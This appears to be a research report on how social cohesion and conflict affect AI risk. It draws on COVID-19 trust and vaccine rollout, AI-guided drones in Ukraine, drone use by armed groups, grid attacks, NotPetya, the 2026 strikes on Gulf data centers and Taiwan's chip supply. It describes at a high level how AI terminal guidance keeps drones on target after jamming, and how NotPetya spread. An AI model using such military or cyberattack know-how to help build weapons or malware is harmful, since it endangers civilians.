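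The effect of trust may also have changed over time. *Regional patterns of excess mortality in Germany during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) found that the more trusting German states had fewer excess deaths in the first year, but that excess deaths then rose more in those states than in the others. Germany has only 16 states, so this could be due to chance. States that protected frail people in the first year may also have had more frail people still alive who then died later.

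*Political trust in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Devine, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) combined 67 studies and found small to moderate correlations between political trust and outcomes such as vaccine hesitancy. The kind of trust also matters. *Trust and vaccine hesitancy during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jennings, Valgarðsson and colleagues, 2023) found that trust in government strongly predicted willingness to be vaccinated across 113 countries. But in seven countries where people were asked more detailed questions, the most reliable predictors were trust in health institutions and a general tendency to believe in conspiracies. This is mildly encouraging, because a respected health agency might still persuade people who distrust the government.

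In 2026, *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* reported that Americans' political views began to predict their health during the 2010s, but consistently predicted deaths only after 2020.

### Operation Warp Speed

The United States was bitterly divided in 2020, but it still helped produce effective vaccines faster than almost anyone had thought possible. In May 2020, the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, a joint effort of the health and defense departments. It backed several vaccines that used different technologies, in case some failed, and paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which vaccines would work. A company may save many months by building a production line before it has trial results, but it risks losing a lot of money, and the government took on most of that risk.

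Pfizer turned down money for development but accepted an order of nearly $2 billion for 100 million doses, payable if its vaccine succeeded. American regulators authorized that vaccine on December 11, 2020, and Moderna's a week later, about eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. The program was only partly responsible for this speed, because both vaccines drew on many years of earlier research and Pfizer's partner, BioNTech, is a German company.

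Developing the vaccines required money, a few agencies and companies, and tens of thousands of trial volunteers. This could work even if Republicans and Democrats disliked each other. Even the money was fairly easy to get, since much of it came from a relief law that the Senate had passed in March by 96 votes to 0.

Vaccine delivery went less well. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a first dose. The cause was mainly poor logistics, since far more people wanted the vaccine than could get it. By the following summer there was enough for everyone, but millions of people didn't want it. In September 2021, about 90 percent of Democrats told pollsters they had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than 60 percent of Republicans, even though a Republican president had launched the program.

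Britain had a similar experience without the same partisan split. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry published its *Vaccines and therapeutics (Module 4) Report* in April 2026, and its chair, Baroness Hallett, called the vaccination program "an extraordinary feat." Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds* gives an estimate of 450,000 lives saved in England alone. The Doctor's *Praise for covid vaccine roll out* says the success owed much to Britain's strength in biomedical research. But uptake was lower in poor areas and in some ethnic minority communities. Garden Court North's *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 4 report* (2026), by lawyers who acted at the inquiry for bereaved families and people injured by vaccines, stresses the finding that governments and health services must rebuild trust.

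In both countries, low cohesion did more harm where success required millions of people to comply than where it required money and a few capable organizations. This was not a controlled experiment, and nobody knows whether a more united America would have had a vaccine sooner. Politicians also had an unusually strong reason to spend, because the virus was killing thousands of people a day. But Wallace and colleagues' results fit the same pattern, since the gap between the parties opened only once individuals could choose whether to take the vaccine.

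### Applying the distinction to AI

Distrust threatens public compliance more than any other task in managing AI risk. If someone used AI to start an epidemic, a divided country with a strong drug industry might develop a vaccine within months and then fail to persuade enough people to take it. COVID-19 is a direct precedent for that situation, but only an analogy for the other four tasks.

Only some repairs would need the public's help. Engineers could restore a power grid on their own, but they could not secure every household's devices. Repair can also fail for lack of organization even when everyone wants help, as the slow start of American vaccination showed.

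Noticing danger depends on whether a few well-placed people can speak up. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness. People in China report very high trust in government in surveys, but that did not prevent the reprimand. An AI company whose staff are afraid to report a dangerous model would have the same problem whether or not the society around it was divided.

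The Senate's 96–0 vote suggests that hostile parties can still agree in an emergency, at least on spending money. Talks on a further relief package then lasted from the summer until December, as the shock wore off and the election approached. A divided country might therefore respond quickly to a frightening AI incident but have trouble agreeing on anything that takes longer.

Enforcement remained fairly strong in 2020, even under political pressure. That autumn the US Food and Drug Administration wanted at least two months of safety data on a typical trial volunteer before it would authorize a vaccine, which made authorization before the November election very unlikely. The White House delayed the guidance for about two weeks, but the agency published it in October and vaccine developers complied.

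AI regulators would probably have a harder time than vaccine regulators did. Vaccine makers needed regulatory approval to sell anything, and the government was offering them billions of dollars to do what they already wanted. Rules on frontier AI may require companies to delay or give up a profitable product while their rivals carry on. Operation Warp Speed is therefore better evidence that a polarized country can pay for defenses, such as a crash program to fix software flaws, than that it can restrain AI developers.

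Public distrust can also eventually affect the small groups through elections. In August 2025 the US health department, led by a secretary who had long criticized vaccines, canceled 22 projects worth nearly $500 million to develop mRNA vaccines, the type that Pfizer and Moderna had made. A program to defend against AI risks could lose its funding in the same way five years after an emergency, even if public distrust did not affect it at the time.

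## Weapons development and attacks on infrastructure in the war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 sped up weapons development, much as an emergency in 2020 led the US government to speed up a technology that saves lives. Drones that can steer themselves into a target were still rare at the start of 2025, but both armies were using them by late 2026. Unlike the epidemics and the Soviet collapse, this is direct evidence about AI, although the AI in a drone is much simpler than a frontier model.

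### From hand-flown drones to AI guidance

The most common attack drone at the front is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft that a pilot flies by watching video from its camera. Most FPV drones need a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Axe (2026) recounts in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team in the winter of 2024–2025 came away "a bit disillusioned."

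AI guidance can keep a drone on target after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. The pilot chooses the target while the link still works, and software steers the drone over the last stretch, about 500 meters according to Forces News' *Ukraine's artificial intelligence breakthrough on the battlefield*. Other software works out a drone's position without GPS, or marks vehicles and soldiers in its video feed.

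*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the American think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officers and manufacturers, says that Ukraine built nearly 2 million drones in 2024 and that its forces began buying 10,000 with AI features, about 0.5% as many. According to Axe, AI targeting reached first-person-view (FPV) drones on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range drones in 2026, when they began hitting Russian supply convoys far behind the front. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) cites a defense source who said that Ukraine had used that many of the American-made Hornets in three months, and that most of those strikes relied on AI guidance.

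KSE Institute (2026), a research group at the Kyiv School of Economics, estimates that the value of Ukraine's total drone output more than doubled in 2025, to $6.3 billion. The true figure is probably higher, because some brigades build their own drones. Ukraine planned to build 7 million drones in 2026 (Euromaidan Press, *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*), but the plan still depended heavily on Chinese parts.

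It is harder to say how much AI improves the drones. CSIS reports that automated navigation raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. At those rates, a unit needs five to ten hand-flown drones per hit, but only one or two with AI. Kirichenko (2025) also estimates accuracy at around 80 percent with AI, but at 30–50 percent without it, which would make the improvement about twofold. Pilots' skill and the amount of jamming vary a lot, and many of these numbers come from people who make or use the drones.

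### Why development was so fast

Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia, so it has had a strong reason to replace soldiers with machines. The government has also made it easy for small companies to develop weapons. In 2023 it set up Brave1, which gives developers grants and connects them with military units. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* says that its online marketplace now offers 46 AI products, that more than 200 companies make drones with AI, and that the ministry wants AI on every drone at the front.

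Data may be the most valuable thing the war produced. More than 100 companies train their models on Brave1's collection of images and sensor readings, and a second platform has 5 million labeled video frames from the battlefield. No army at peace has comparable data. In March 2026 Ukraine also opened battlefield data to its allies for training drone software, as Reuters reported in *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*.

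KSE Institute mentions thousands of charities and volunteer foundations that buy equipment for the army, many of them funded by small donations from ordinary people. In Ukraine, social cohesion also helped to build weapons faster, although this debate usually treats it as something that helps a society control dangerous technology.

The war in Ukraine is strong evidence against the idea that conflict slows AI development, at least for military AI. Each side's jamming gave the other a reason to make its drones more autonomous. CSIS found that rivals could copy a drone's hardware within weeks, though encrypted software took longer.

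The war probably did much less to speed up frontier models. Ukrainian companies mostly train small models on small datasets, often starting from free software, so that the models can run on cheap chips inside the drone. This work needs neither giant data centers nor the leading AI labs. A country could therefore be years ahead in military drones without getting any closer to AI that can do a scientist's job.

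### How much autonomy is real?

Good evidence shows that drones finish attacks by themselves after a person has chosen the target. Software that spots possible targets and shows them to the pilot is also common, but imperfect. By the ministry's own figures, one of its systems detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment visible in video.

It is much less clear whether drones choose whom to attack without anyone's approval. The ministry says a human operator always makes the final decision. In its interviews, CSIS found no fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, and Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* gave the same assessment about a year later. But according to an article carried by The Lowdown Blog (2026), SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer, has been quietly testing software that can single out people.

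By December 2026 Russia had some drone designs that could find, select and strike targets without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Drones with autonomous guidance hit Kyiv on December 2. It is unclear whether any of them selected its own target, since "autonomous guidance" may only mean that a drone can navigate without satellites.

Headlines can add to the confusion. One from RFE/RL's Ukrainian service says drones now find and hit targets "without an operator." But the quotation beneath it describes AI that spots a target a kilometer away and marks it with a small square, which sounds like help for a pilot who is still watching.

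Official assurances about human control are also weaker than they sound, because AI guidance is valued mainly for working after the operator has lost contact with the drone. If a civilian steps into view at that point, nobody can call the drone back. A person decided to attack, but did so a few seconds or minutes earlier, before anyone could know what the drone would find.

Ukraine's reasons for keeping people involved are partly practical. GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* describes a case in which software classified a Ukrainian soldier as Russian. Nobody died, but the incident made the developers reluctant to hand the decision over to software. That reluctance might fade as the software improves. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has cautioned that AI might take the lead in combat decisions as early as 2027 (Kakissis, 2026, *How AI drones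 are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*).

### Drones in other wars

Cheap armed drones have spread widely since the invasion. ACLED, a nonprofit that records political violence around the world, found that armed groups outside government control used drones in at least 17 countries in 2025.

The table uses ACLED's figures for Latin America and Sudan, as reported in The Guardian, Amaya's *Drones are becoming organized crime's weapon of choice in Latin America*, and The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). The count for West and Central Africa is from Lyammouri and Milnes's *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel* (2026).

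| Place | What the figures count | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colombia | Drone attacks | 1 in 2023 | 149 in 2025 |
| Latin America | Events involving armed drones | About 190 from 2018 to 2024 | About 480 from January 2025 to August 2026 |
| Seven countries in West and Central Africa | Drone incidents by armed groups | None documented before September 2023 | 245 by July 2026 |
| Sudan | People killed by drones | About 380 in 2024 | At least 2,670 in 2025 |

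Counts like these depend on what observers notice and how they classify it. Colombia's defense ministry recorded 333 attacks in 2025, more than twice ACLED's number. But both counts rose steeply, and better reporting is unlikely to explain such a large, rapid increase.

Lyammouri and Milnes also found that new capabilities were spreading faster among armed groups in the region, with the lag between one group adopting a capability and another doing the same narrowing to as little as two months. Armies were slower to adapt, and defenders used counter-drone equipment in only ten of the 245 incidents over almost three years.

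Governments are also buying drones. By early 2025, at least 31 African countries had acquired them. Turkey was the leading supplier, with 32 agreements according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts*. In Haiti, where gangs control much of the capital, Human Rights Watch found that drone strikes by the security forces had killed at least 1,243 people in less than a year, including 17 children.

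Drones can do enormous harm to civilians. UN monitors attributed to drones nearly three quarters of the civilian deaths they documented in Sudan in the first ten months of 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Vanishing Front Line* (2026). In Colombia, the UN's mine clearance agency has started to apply its experience with landmines and homemade bombs to drones (UNMAS, 2026).

Ukraine is only one source of the drone technology that non-state groups use. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* that more than 90 percent of drone attacks by such groups take place in the Middle East and North Africa. The Houthis in Yemen were flying explosive drones years before the invasion of Ukraine. Russia's best-known long-range drone, the Shahed, is an Iranian design, so in that case the technology spread from the Middle East to Ukraine.

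SpaceWar (2025) reported that Tuareg rebels in Mali have used tactics learned from Ukrainian intelligence against the army and its Russian allies. An analyst quoted in the story thought Ukraine's claims to be helping the rebels were partly meant to impress its Western partners, so Ukraine may have exaggerated its help. Criminal groups in Latin America also study the war, though War on the Rocks points out that they have their own ideas, such as a remotely piloted submarine for smuggling drugs.

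Most of these groups fly ordinary drones by hand. There is far less evidence that AI guidance has spread beyond states and their suppliers. But armed groups have already acquired the aircraft and the skills to fly them, and software is much easier to copy than either.

### Weak states or open markets?

One explanation for the drones' rapid spread is that weak states cannot control their borders or territory. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, blames porous borders and lax import controls for making commercial drones easy to get. A competing explanation is that anyone with money can now buy a good drone legally. CSIS's *Illicit Innovation* emphasizes this, describing Latin American gangs as rich organizations that adopted drones as commercial models became cheaper and better.

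Falling prices and the example of Ukraine can explain the sudden increase better than state weakness, which long predates it. Mali and Somalia had weak governments long before 2023, and Colombian guerrillas have controlled remote valleys for decades.

State weakness explains where attacks happen better than it explains who can buy a drone. A Dane can order the same drone as a Colombian guerrilla, but Denmark has no armed group defending territory that police rarely enter. In Colombia, attacks are concentrated in rural towns near coca-growing areas and trafficking routes. The Institute for Security Studies, a South African research organization, suggests in *Drones as weapons* that what armed groups acquire depends on outside support, the territory they hold and their technical skill.

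Outside support matters most for the larger weapons. Both sides in Sudan's civil war get drones from abroad. According to ACLED, the army's drones come from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, and its opponents' come through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. Some of these suppliers are strong, orderly states, so stronger border controls in Sudan would not have been enough to keep the drones out.

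The war in Ukraine offers only an analogy for AI, but a worrying one. An open-weight model is even easier to obtain than a commercial drone, since it is free to download and doesn't have to be shipped between countries. A strong state can still arrest people who misuse a model within its borders, but it can do little about users in places that no government controls.

### Attacks on the power grid

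In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours by operating switches by hand. Russia began its main campaign against Ukraine's electricity supply in October 2022, using missiles and Shahed drones, which did much more lasting damage. In the spring and summer of 2024, attacks knocked out about 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, equal to half of the previous winter's peak demand.

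The following winters were harder. In January 2026, with temperatures in Kyiv far below freezing and thousands of apartment buildings without heat, Zelenskyy declared an emergency in the energy sector. He said the country needed 18 gigawatts of electricity and could supply about 11. A joint assessment by the World Bank, the UN, the European Commission and the Ukrainian government put direct war damage to the whole economy at more than $195 billion by the end of 2025. The number of damaged or destroyed energy facilities had grown by about a fifth in a year.

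The grid did not collapse completely, largely because of repair crews. Well over a hundred energy workers have died in the war, some when a second strike hit a site they were repairing. Foreign help also mattered. Ukraine connected its grid to continental Europe's in March 2022, less than three weeks after the invasion, and can now import electricity in an emergency. Lithuania took apart a whole power plant and sent it to Ukraine for parts. The public helped by living with scheduled power cuts and using less electricity in the evenings.

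Repair therefore worked well in a country that was poor by European standards but had skilled engineers, a functioning state, rich allies and a public that mostly blamed Russia for the blackouts. This is an encouraging precedent for recovering from a large cyberattack involving AI, though people might be less patient if they did not know who had attacked them. Data centers are also exposed to physical attack, as strikes in the Gulf showed in 2026.

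### NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, malicious software called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. The attackers had broken into the small Ukrainian company that made M.E.Doc, an accounting program much of the country used to file taxes, and hidden the malware in an update. Once inside a company's network, it moved from computer to computer by itself, partly by using a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid.

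Ukrainian banks, hospitals, airports and ministries lost their systems, and staff at Chernobyl had to monitor radiation by hand. Any foreign company with an office in Ukraine was also at risk. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers. It recovered a crucial part of its network from an office in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the computers offline before the malware arrived. Maersk lost up to $300 million, and the drug company Merck lost more. The White House later estimated total damage at about $10 billion.

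The United States, Britain and other governments blamed Russian military intelligence for the malware, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged six of its officers, none of whom has stood trial. The malware also hit Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, which suggests that its creators either could not control where it spread or did not much care.

Denmark has some of the highest levels of trust in the world and a very capable government, but neither could protect its biggest company, Maersk, from a conflict in which Denmark was not involved. This complicates the idea that each society's own cohesion determines how well it copes with a dangerous technology, because a weapon made for one war can do most of its financial damage elsewhere.

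Three months earlier, Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw that the stolen tool exploited, but like the Ebola vaccine in Congo, it did not reach everyone in time. Many companies had not installed it on all their computers, and the malware could also use stolen passwords to spread to computers that had the patch. The attack did not involve AI, but AI agents that find flaws and adapt as they spread would leave less time for repairs. The AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 made this concern more immediate.

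### What the invasion did to Ukrainian unity

Polls by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) show how quickly an attack can raise trust and how unevenly it lasts.

| Share of Ukrainians who trusted | December 2021 | December 2022 | December 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The armed forces | 72% | 96% | 96% |
| The president | 27% | 84% | 62% |
| The government | 14% | 52% | 26% |
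| Parliament | 11% | 35% | 15% |

Two years after the last prewar poll, trust in parliament had almost returned to its prewar level, while trust in the army had not fallen. Trust in Zelenskyy dropped to 52 percent by December 2024. It recovered in the spring of 2025, after his public quarrel with Donald Trump in the White House, and fell again that summer. In January 2026 it was about 60 percent, still more than double its level before the invasion.

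National identity also grew stronger. In the summer of 2022, around 85 percent of people described themselves primarily as citizens of Ukraine, up from just over 60 percent the year before. The share with a good opinion of Russia fell from 34 percent in February 2022 to 2 percent in May.

The polls exaggerate the change somewhat. KIIS could not survey people in newly occupied areas, and millions more had gone abroad. Some people may also have been reluctant to criticize the government to a stranger on the phone during a war. But neither problem can easily explain why trust in the president tripled, or why most of the trust in parliament disappeared while trust in the army did not.

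Disagreements returned as the war went on. In May 2022 only 10 percent of Ukrainians were willing to give up territory for peace, but by December 2024, 38 percent were. Conscription and corruption also caused resentment. In July 2025 parliament weakened the independence of two anti-corruption agencies, and thousands of people protested in several cities despite martial law. Parliament reversed the change nine days later. That November, one of the agencies accused officials and businessmen of taking about $100 million in kickbacks on contracts at the state nuclear power company, including contracts to protect its plants from attack. Zelenskyy's chief of staff resigned soon afterward.

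The protests may have been a sign of health rather than disunity, since Ukrainians still agreed on resisting Russia and were able to correct their government without splitting the country. The episode is also some evidence that several independent authorities catch errors a single one would miss.

Research on other wars suggests that this mixture is common. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reviewed nearly 20 studies that used surveys and experiments from more than 40 countries. Most compared people in the same country who had suffered more or less violence, often years after the fighting ended. Those who had suffered more tended to join more local organizations, take a larger part in community affairs and behave more generously in experiments with real money. The average effects were modest, but they appeared in places as different as Sierra Leone, Nepal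 and Georgia.

One objection is that violence may not strike at random. Fighters might target villages that were already well organized, or the least cooperative people might leave. Evidence from northern Uganda partly addresses this objection. Rebels there abducted boys and young men more or less indiscriminately, and those who returned were more likely to vote and become community leaders than similar men the rebels had not taken.

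The generosity was mostly toward people's own group. In Georgia and Sierra Leone, researchers asked children and young adults to divide rewards between themselves and an anonymous partner. Those most affected by war were more willing to share equally with someone from their own group, but not with an outsider. Bauer and colleagues consider this pattern tentative because few of the studies compared insiders with outsiders, and the outsiders were not always former enemies. They warn that stronger local ties do not necessarily promote wider peace.

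Ukraine fits this fairly well, though it was defending itself against another state and most of the studies concern civil wars. Ukrainians united against an attacker whom nearly everyone could identify, and they trusted the army far more than the politicians. By analogy, an AI attack blamed on a foreign enemy might unite a country. That unity would probably make the country better at repair and at building defenses, but less willing to accept limits on its own AI.

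### Talks on limits for autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty on inhumane weapons whose members decide by consensus. In December 2021, two months before the invasion, the members had already failed to agree even to start negotiating binding rules. Russia and the United States were among the opponents.

The war made the UN talks on autonomous weapons harder. In March 2022 Russia complained that travel restrictions discriminated against its delegation and blocked the agenda, so diplomats could only hold informal discussions. Many countries then turned to the UN General Assembly, where no single government has a veto, though the Assembly cannot enforce a ban. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold further talks in New York, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against.

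Ukraine abstained. In a white paper, its digital ministry promised to follow international law but aimed not to limit military AI, according to GZERO Media. Zelenskyy nevertheless told the General Assembly in September 2025 that the world needed rules for AI in weapons as urgently as it needed to stop the spread of nuclear arms. He said it was only a matter of time before drones attacked people "all by themselves" (Michigan Public's *Ukraine issues a stark warning about a global arms race*, 2025). He also warned that such weapons could reach terrorists and cartels, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet.

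A country fighting for survival can, without hypocrisy, want a ban that binds everyone and refuse to disarm alone, especially if its enemy opposes the ban. Several of Russia's other neighbors, including Poland and the Baltic states, also abstained in 2024. They had previously supported less restrictive proposals, and the war gave them little reason to accept limits on their own weapons.

The United States, which had voted for the 2024 resolution, joined Russia in opposing a new one in a General Assembly committee in November 2025. The resolution still passed by 156 votes to 5, so most countries supported rules that the countries with the most advanced weapons opposed. The Geneva group's mandate ran until a review conference in November 2026, and the group still operated under the consensus rule that had let one government delay its work in 2022.

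## The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers and a possible war over Taiwan

The war in Ukraine sped up military AI without harming the large data centers that frontier models need, but a 2026 war in the Gulf did damage data centers. At the end of February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against neighbors that host American forces, and some of its drones hit buildings belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reports that these were probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any war. The strikes hurt customers in the region but had little effect on AI. A war over Taiwan could affect AI far more, because most of the world's advanced AI chips come from there.

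### What the drones hit

AWS splits each region into availability zones, which are separate data centers with their own power, cooling and networks. Its region in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has three. According to AWS's public log of the failures (AWS, 2026), "objects" struck a data center in one UAE zone at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1 and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power to the building, including its backup generators. About 17 hours later, a second UAE zone and one in Bahrain failed within minutes of each other.

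After the first strike, AWS advised customers to start replacements in the other two zones. Customers who chose the zone that failed the next morning went offline again. For a time nobody could start a new virtual computer anywhere in the UAE region, and Amazon's main storage service often failed to save or return files. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports about 60 disrupted services. Banks, payment systems and delivery apps had outages.

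AWS's repair estimate grew from hours on March 1 to at least a day on March 2 and several months on April 30, when AWS also stopped billing customers in both regions. On September 15, by which time most customers had moved out, it gave up on recovering some of the data. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) explains that customers lost whatever they had stored only in the first zone in the UAE or only in the Bahrain region. AWS is replacing equipment in the UAE and has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

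### What Iran claimed

AWS confirmed on March 2 that drones had struck two of its UAE sites directly and that a nearby strike had damaged a third site in Bahrain. Iran's aim is less clear. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. An Iranian news agency said the Bahrain site was a deliberate target. AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim. It is plausible, since the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks. But it isn't publicly known whether any of that work ran at these sites or whether the strikes interrupted it.

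Iran later announced two more attacks on Amazon in Bahrain. The claims in the table come from China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026) and Aaj TV's *Iran says it strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026). The satellite evidence comes from Bloomberg, as relayed in Drecksler's *Iran hits two Amazon data centers in Bahrain with cruise missiles* (2026).

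| Date | Iran's claim | Other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 1–2 | It attacked Amazon for helping the US military | AWS confirms two direct hits in the UAE and damage from a nearby strike in Bahrain |
| Early April | It destroyed Amazon's center in Bahrain | AWS says a second Bahrain zone failed that month, which took the whole region offline |
| July 21 | It destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles | Satellite images show damage at two sites, but not how severe it is |

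Iran announced twice in four months that it had destroyed Amazon's operations in Bahrain. Unless it meant different buildings, the April claim was an exaggeration, although something did knock out a second zone. The April strike came a day after the Guards threatened several big American technology companies (Daily Sabah, *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*), which makes an accident less likely. The July missiles can't have caused the outage, since the region had been down since spring. They came after a ceasefire agreed on June 17 had collapsed (Tom's Hardware), and they may have ruined equipment from which AWS still hoped to recover data.

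### Why the backups failed

Amazon designed its storage service to survive the complete loss of one zone, but it could not work properly with two of the three UAE zones down. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the zones are meant to take over from one another after a local failure such as a fire or a power cut, and that customers are responsible for keeping copies farther away.

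This works well if failures are independent. If each zone has a 1 percent chance of a long failure in a given year, the chance that at least two of three fail is about 0.03 percent, or less than once in 3,000 years. But an enemy that has hit one data center may well attack another. If the first failure makes a second one 50 percent likely, the chance rises to about 1.5 percent, roughly fifty times higher. AWS keeps the zones of a region within about 100 kilometers of each other so that copies of data can stay synchronized, and long-range drones can easily cover that distance.

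A copy in Europe would have been safe. But it costs money, it takes longer to reach, and laws on where data may be kept could rule it out for some banks and public bodies. Many customers had presumably decided that guarding against the risk wasn't worth the trouble, which was a reasonable judgment before 2026.

Neither the UAE nor Bahrain is a fragmented society. Emergency services came quickly, and the authorities worked with AWS on repairs. But the countries' cohesion could not have prevented the strikes, just as Denmark's could not have prevented NotPetya from hitting Maersk.

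### Did the strikes slow AI?

The strikes probably had no measurable effect on frontier AI. The services that failed included Bedrock, through which Amazon's customers use AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to train their own. This inconvenienced local businesses, but they could use the same services in other regions. No lab is known to have been training a frontier model at the damaged sites. Amazon planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure, so the losses in the Gulf were small compared with even one company's investment.

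Destroying a data center also doesn't destroy the models that run there. Even the largest open-weight model would take less than 20 minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, while chips are much harder to replace.

The larger effect may be on where companies build next. In 2025, the UAE and several American companies announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw 5 gigawatts of power, making it one of the biggest outside the United States. In April 2026, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening its first part, the $30 billion Stargate UAE cluster, with a map and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story based on six unnamed sources, says officials now expect to spread most of the project across the country. Officials are also considering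 air defenses, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, sites inside mountains. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was going ahead as planned.

OpenAI was supposed to take a fifth of the campus, but more than a year after the announcement it had signed no lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. The war can't be the whole reason, since nine months had passed without a lease before the war started. OpenAI says it is making good progress with the UAE.

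The Emirati plans would make the data centers safer from drones but probably harder for outsiders to monitor. An inspector can find a 26-square-kilometer campus on a satellite image but could miss a hall inside a mountain. Any treaty that limits AI by counting chips would therefore be harder to verify if countries expect their data centers to be bombed.

### Taiwan's place in the chip supply

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used for AI but, like most of its competitors, relies on the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC produces around 90 percent of the world's most advanced processors. ASML, a Dutch company, builds the machines that print the circuits. South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory. The final step, advanced packaging, joins processor and memory into one unit, and most of it also happens in Taiwan.

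China claims Taiwan as its territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. Users of Manifold, a prediction market that runs mostly on play money, at one point put the chance of an invasion at about 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030. Play-money markets are not very reliable on questions like this, but few specialists would call the risk negligible.

A blockade of Taiwan might stop chip production without damaging a single factory. Taiwan imports almost all its energy and stores enough natural gas for only a couple of weeks. In recent years it has bought roughly a third of its gas from Qatar. Those shipments pass through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran closed in March 2026, so a war in the Gulf can also threaten Taiwan's chip industry. Production could resume fairly soon after a blockade ended, but an invasion would probably destroy or disable the factories. Bloomberg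 reported in 2024 that ASML could shut down its machines in Taiwan remotely if China invaded. Even if the factory buildings survived, China would need the help of TSMC's engineers, some of whom know things that nobody has written down.

It is unclear whether the United States or China would lose more from a war. American and Chinese companies both depend heavily on Taiwan, and a war would also end whatever chip sales to China the United States still allowed. China could keep its own chip factories running unless someone bombed them, though their chips are not as good. A crisis could also speed up Chinese AI if China used a blockade to extract concessions, because a settlement might give it better access to TSMC's chips or ASML's machines.

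### How long would a war delay AI?

Published estimates of the disruption differ widely, partly because they measure different things. At the low end, one report estimated that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. In 2021, the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that replacing Taiwan's contract chip factories would take at least three years and $350 billion. At the high end, a 2022 forecast was that the world's microprocessor output would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

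These numbers are partly compatible, because a competitor could learn to make chips as good as TSMC's in 20 months and still need many more years to make as many. The 15-year forecast is hard to believe unless the rest of the industry collapsed as well, because Intel and Samsung make advanced chips outside Taiwan and governments would spend enormous sums to expand production. Samsung's main factories are in South Korea, though, which might be drawn into the war.

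None of these is an estimate of the delay to AI itself. Existing chips would keep working, and researchers would keep finding ways to get more out of them. A rough calculation shows which assumptions matter most. Suppose that in peacetime the largest AI projects use $g$ times as much computing power each year, and that better algorithms make each unit of it go $a$ times as far. A milestone $T$ years away then requires a total improvement of $(ga)^T$. If war cuts the yearly factors to $g'$ and $a'$, but the government merges projects so that the largest one immediately has $m$ times as much computing power, the milestone is now

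$$T' = \frac{T\ln(ga) - \ln m}{\ln(g'a')}$$

years away. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year, and that the amount needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain per year. The table uses $g = 4$ and $a = 3$ for a milestone that is two years away in peacetime. The wartime values are invented.

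| What happens in the war | Years to the milestone | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new chips, algorithms improve as before | 4.5 | 2.5 years |
| The same, but merging projects gives the largest one four times the computing power | 3.3 | 1.3 years |
| Factories outside Taiwan allow growth of 1.5 times a year, algorithms improve as before | 3.3 | 1.3 years |
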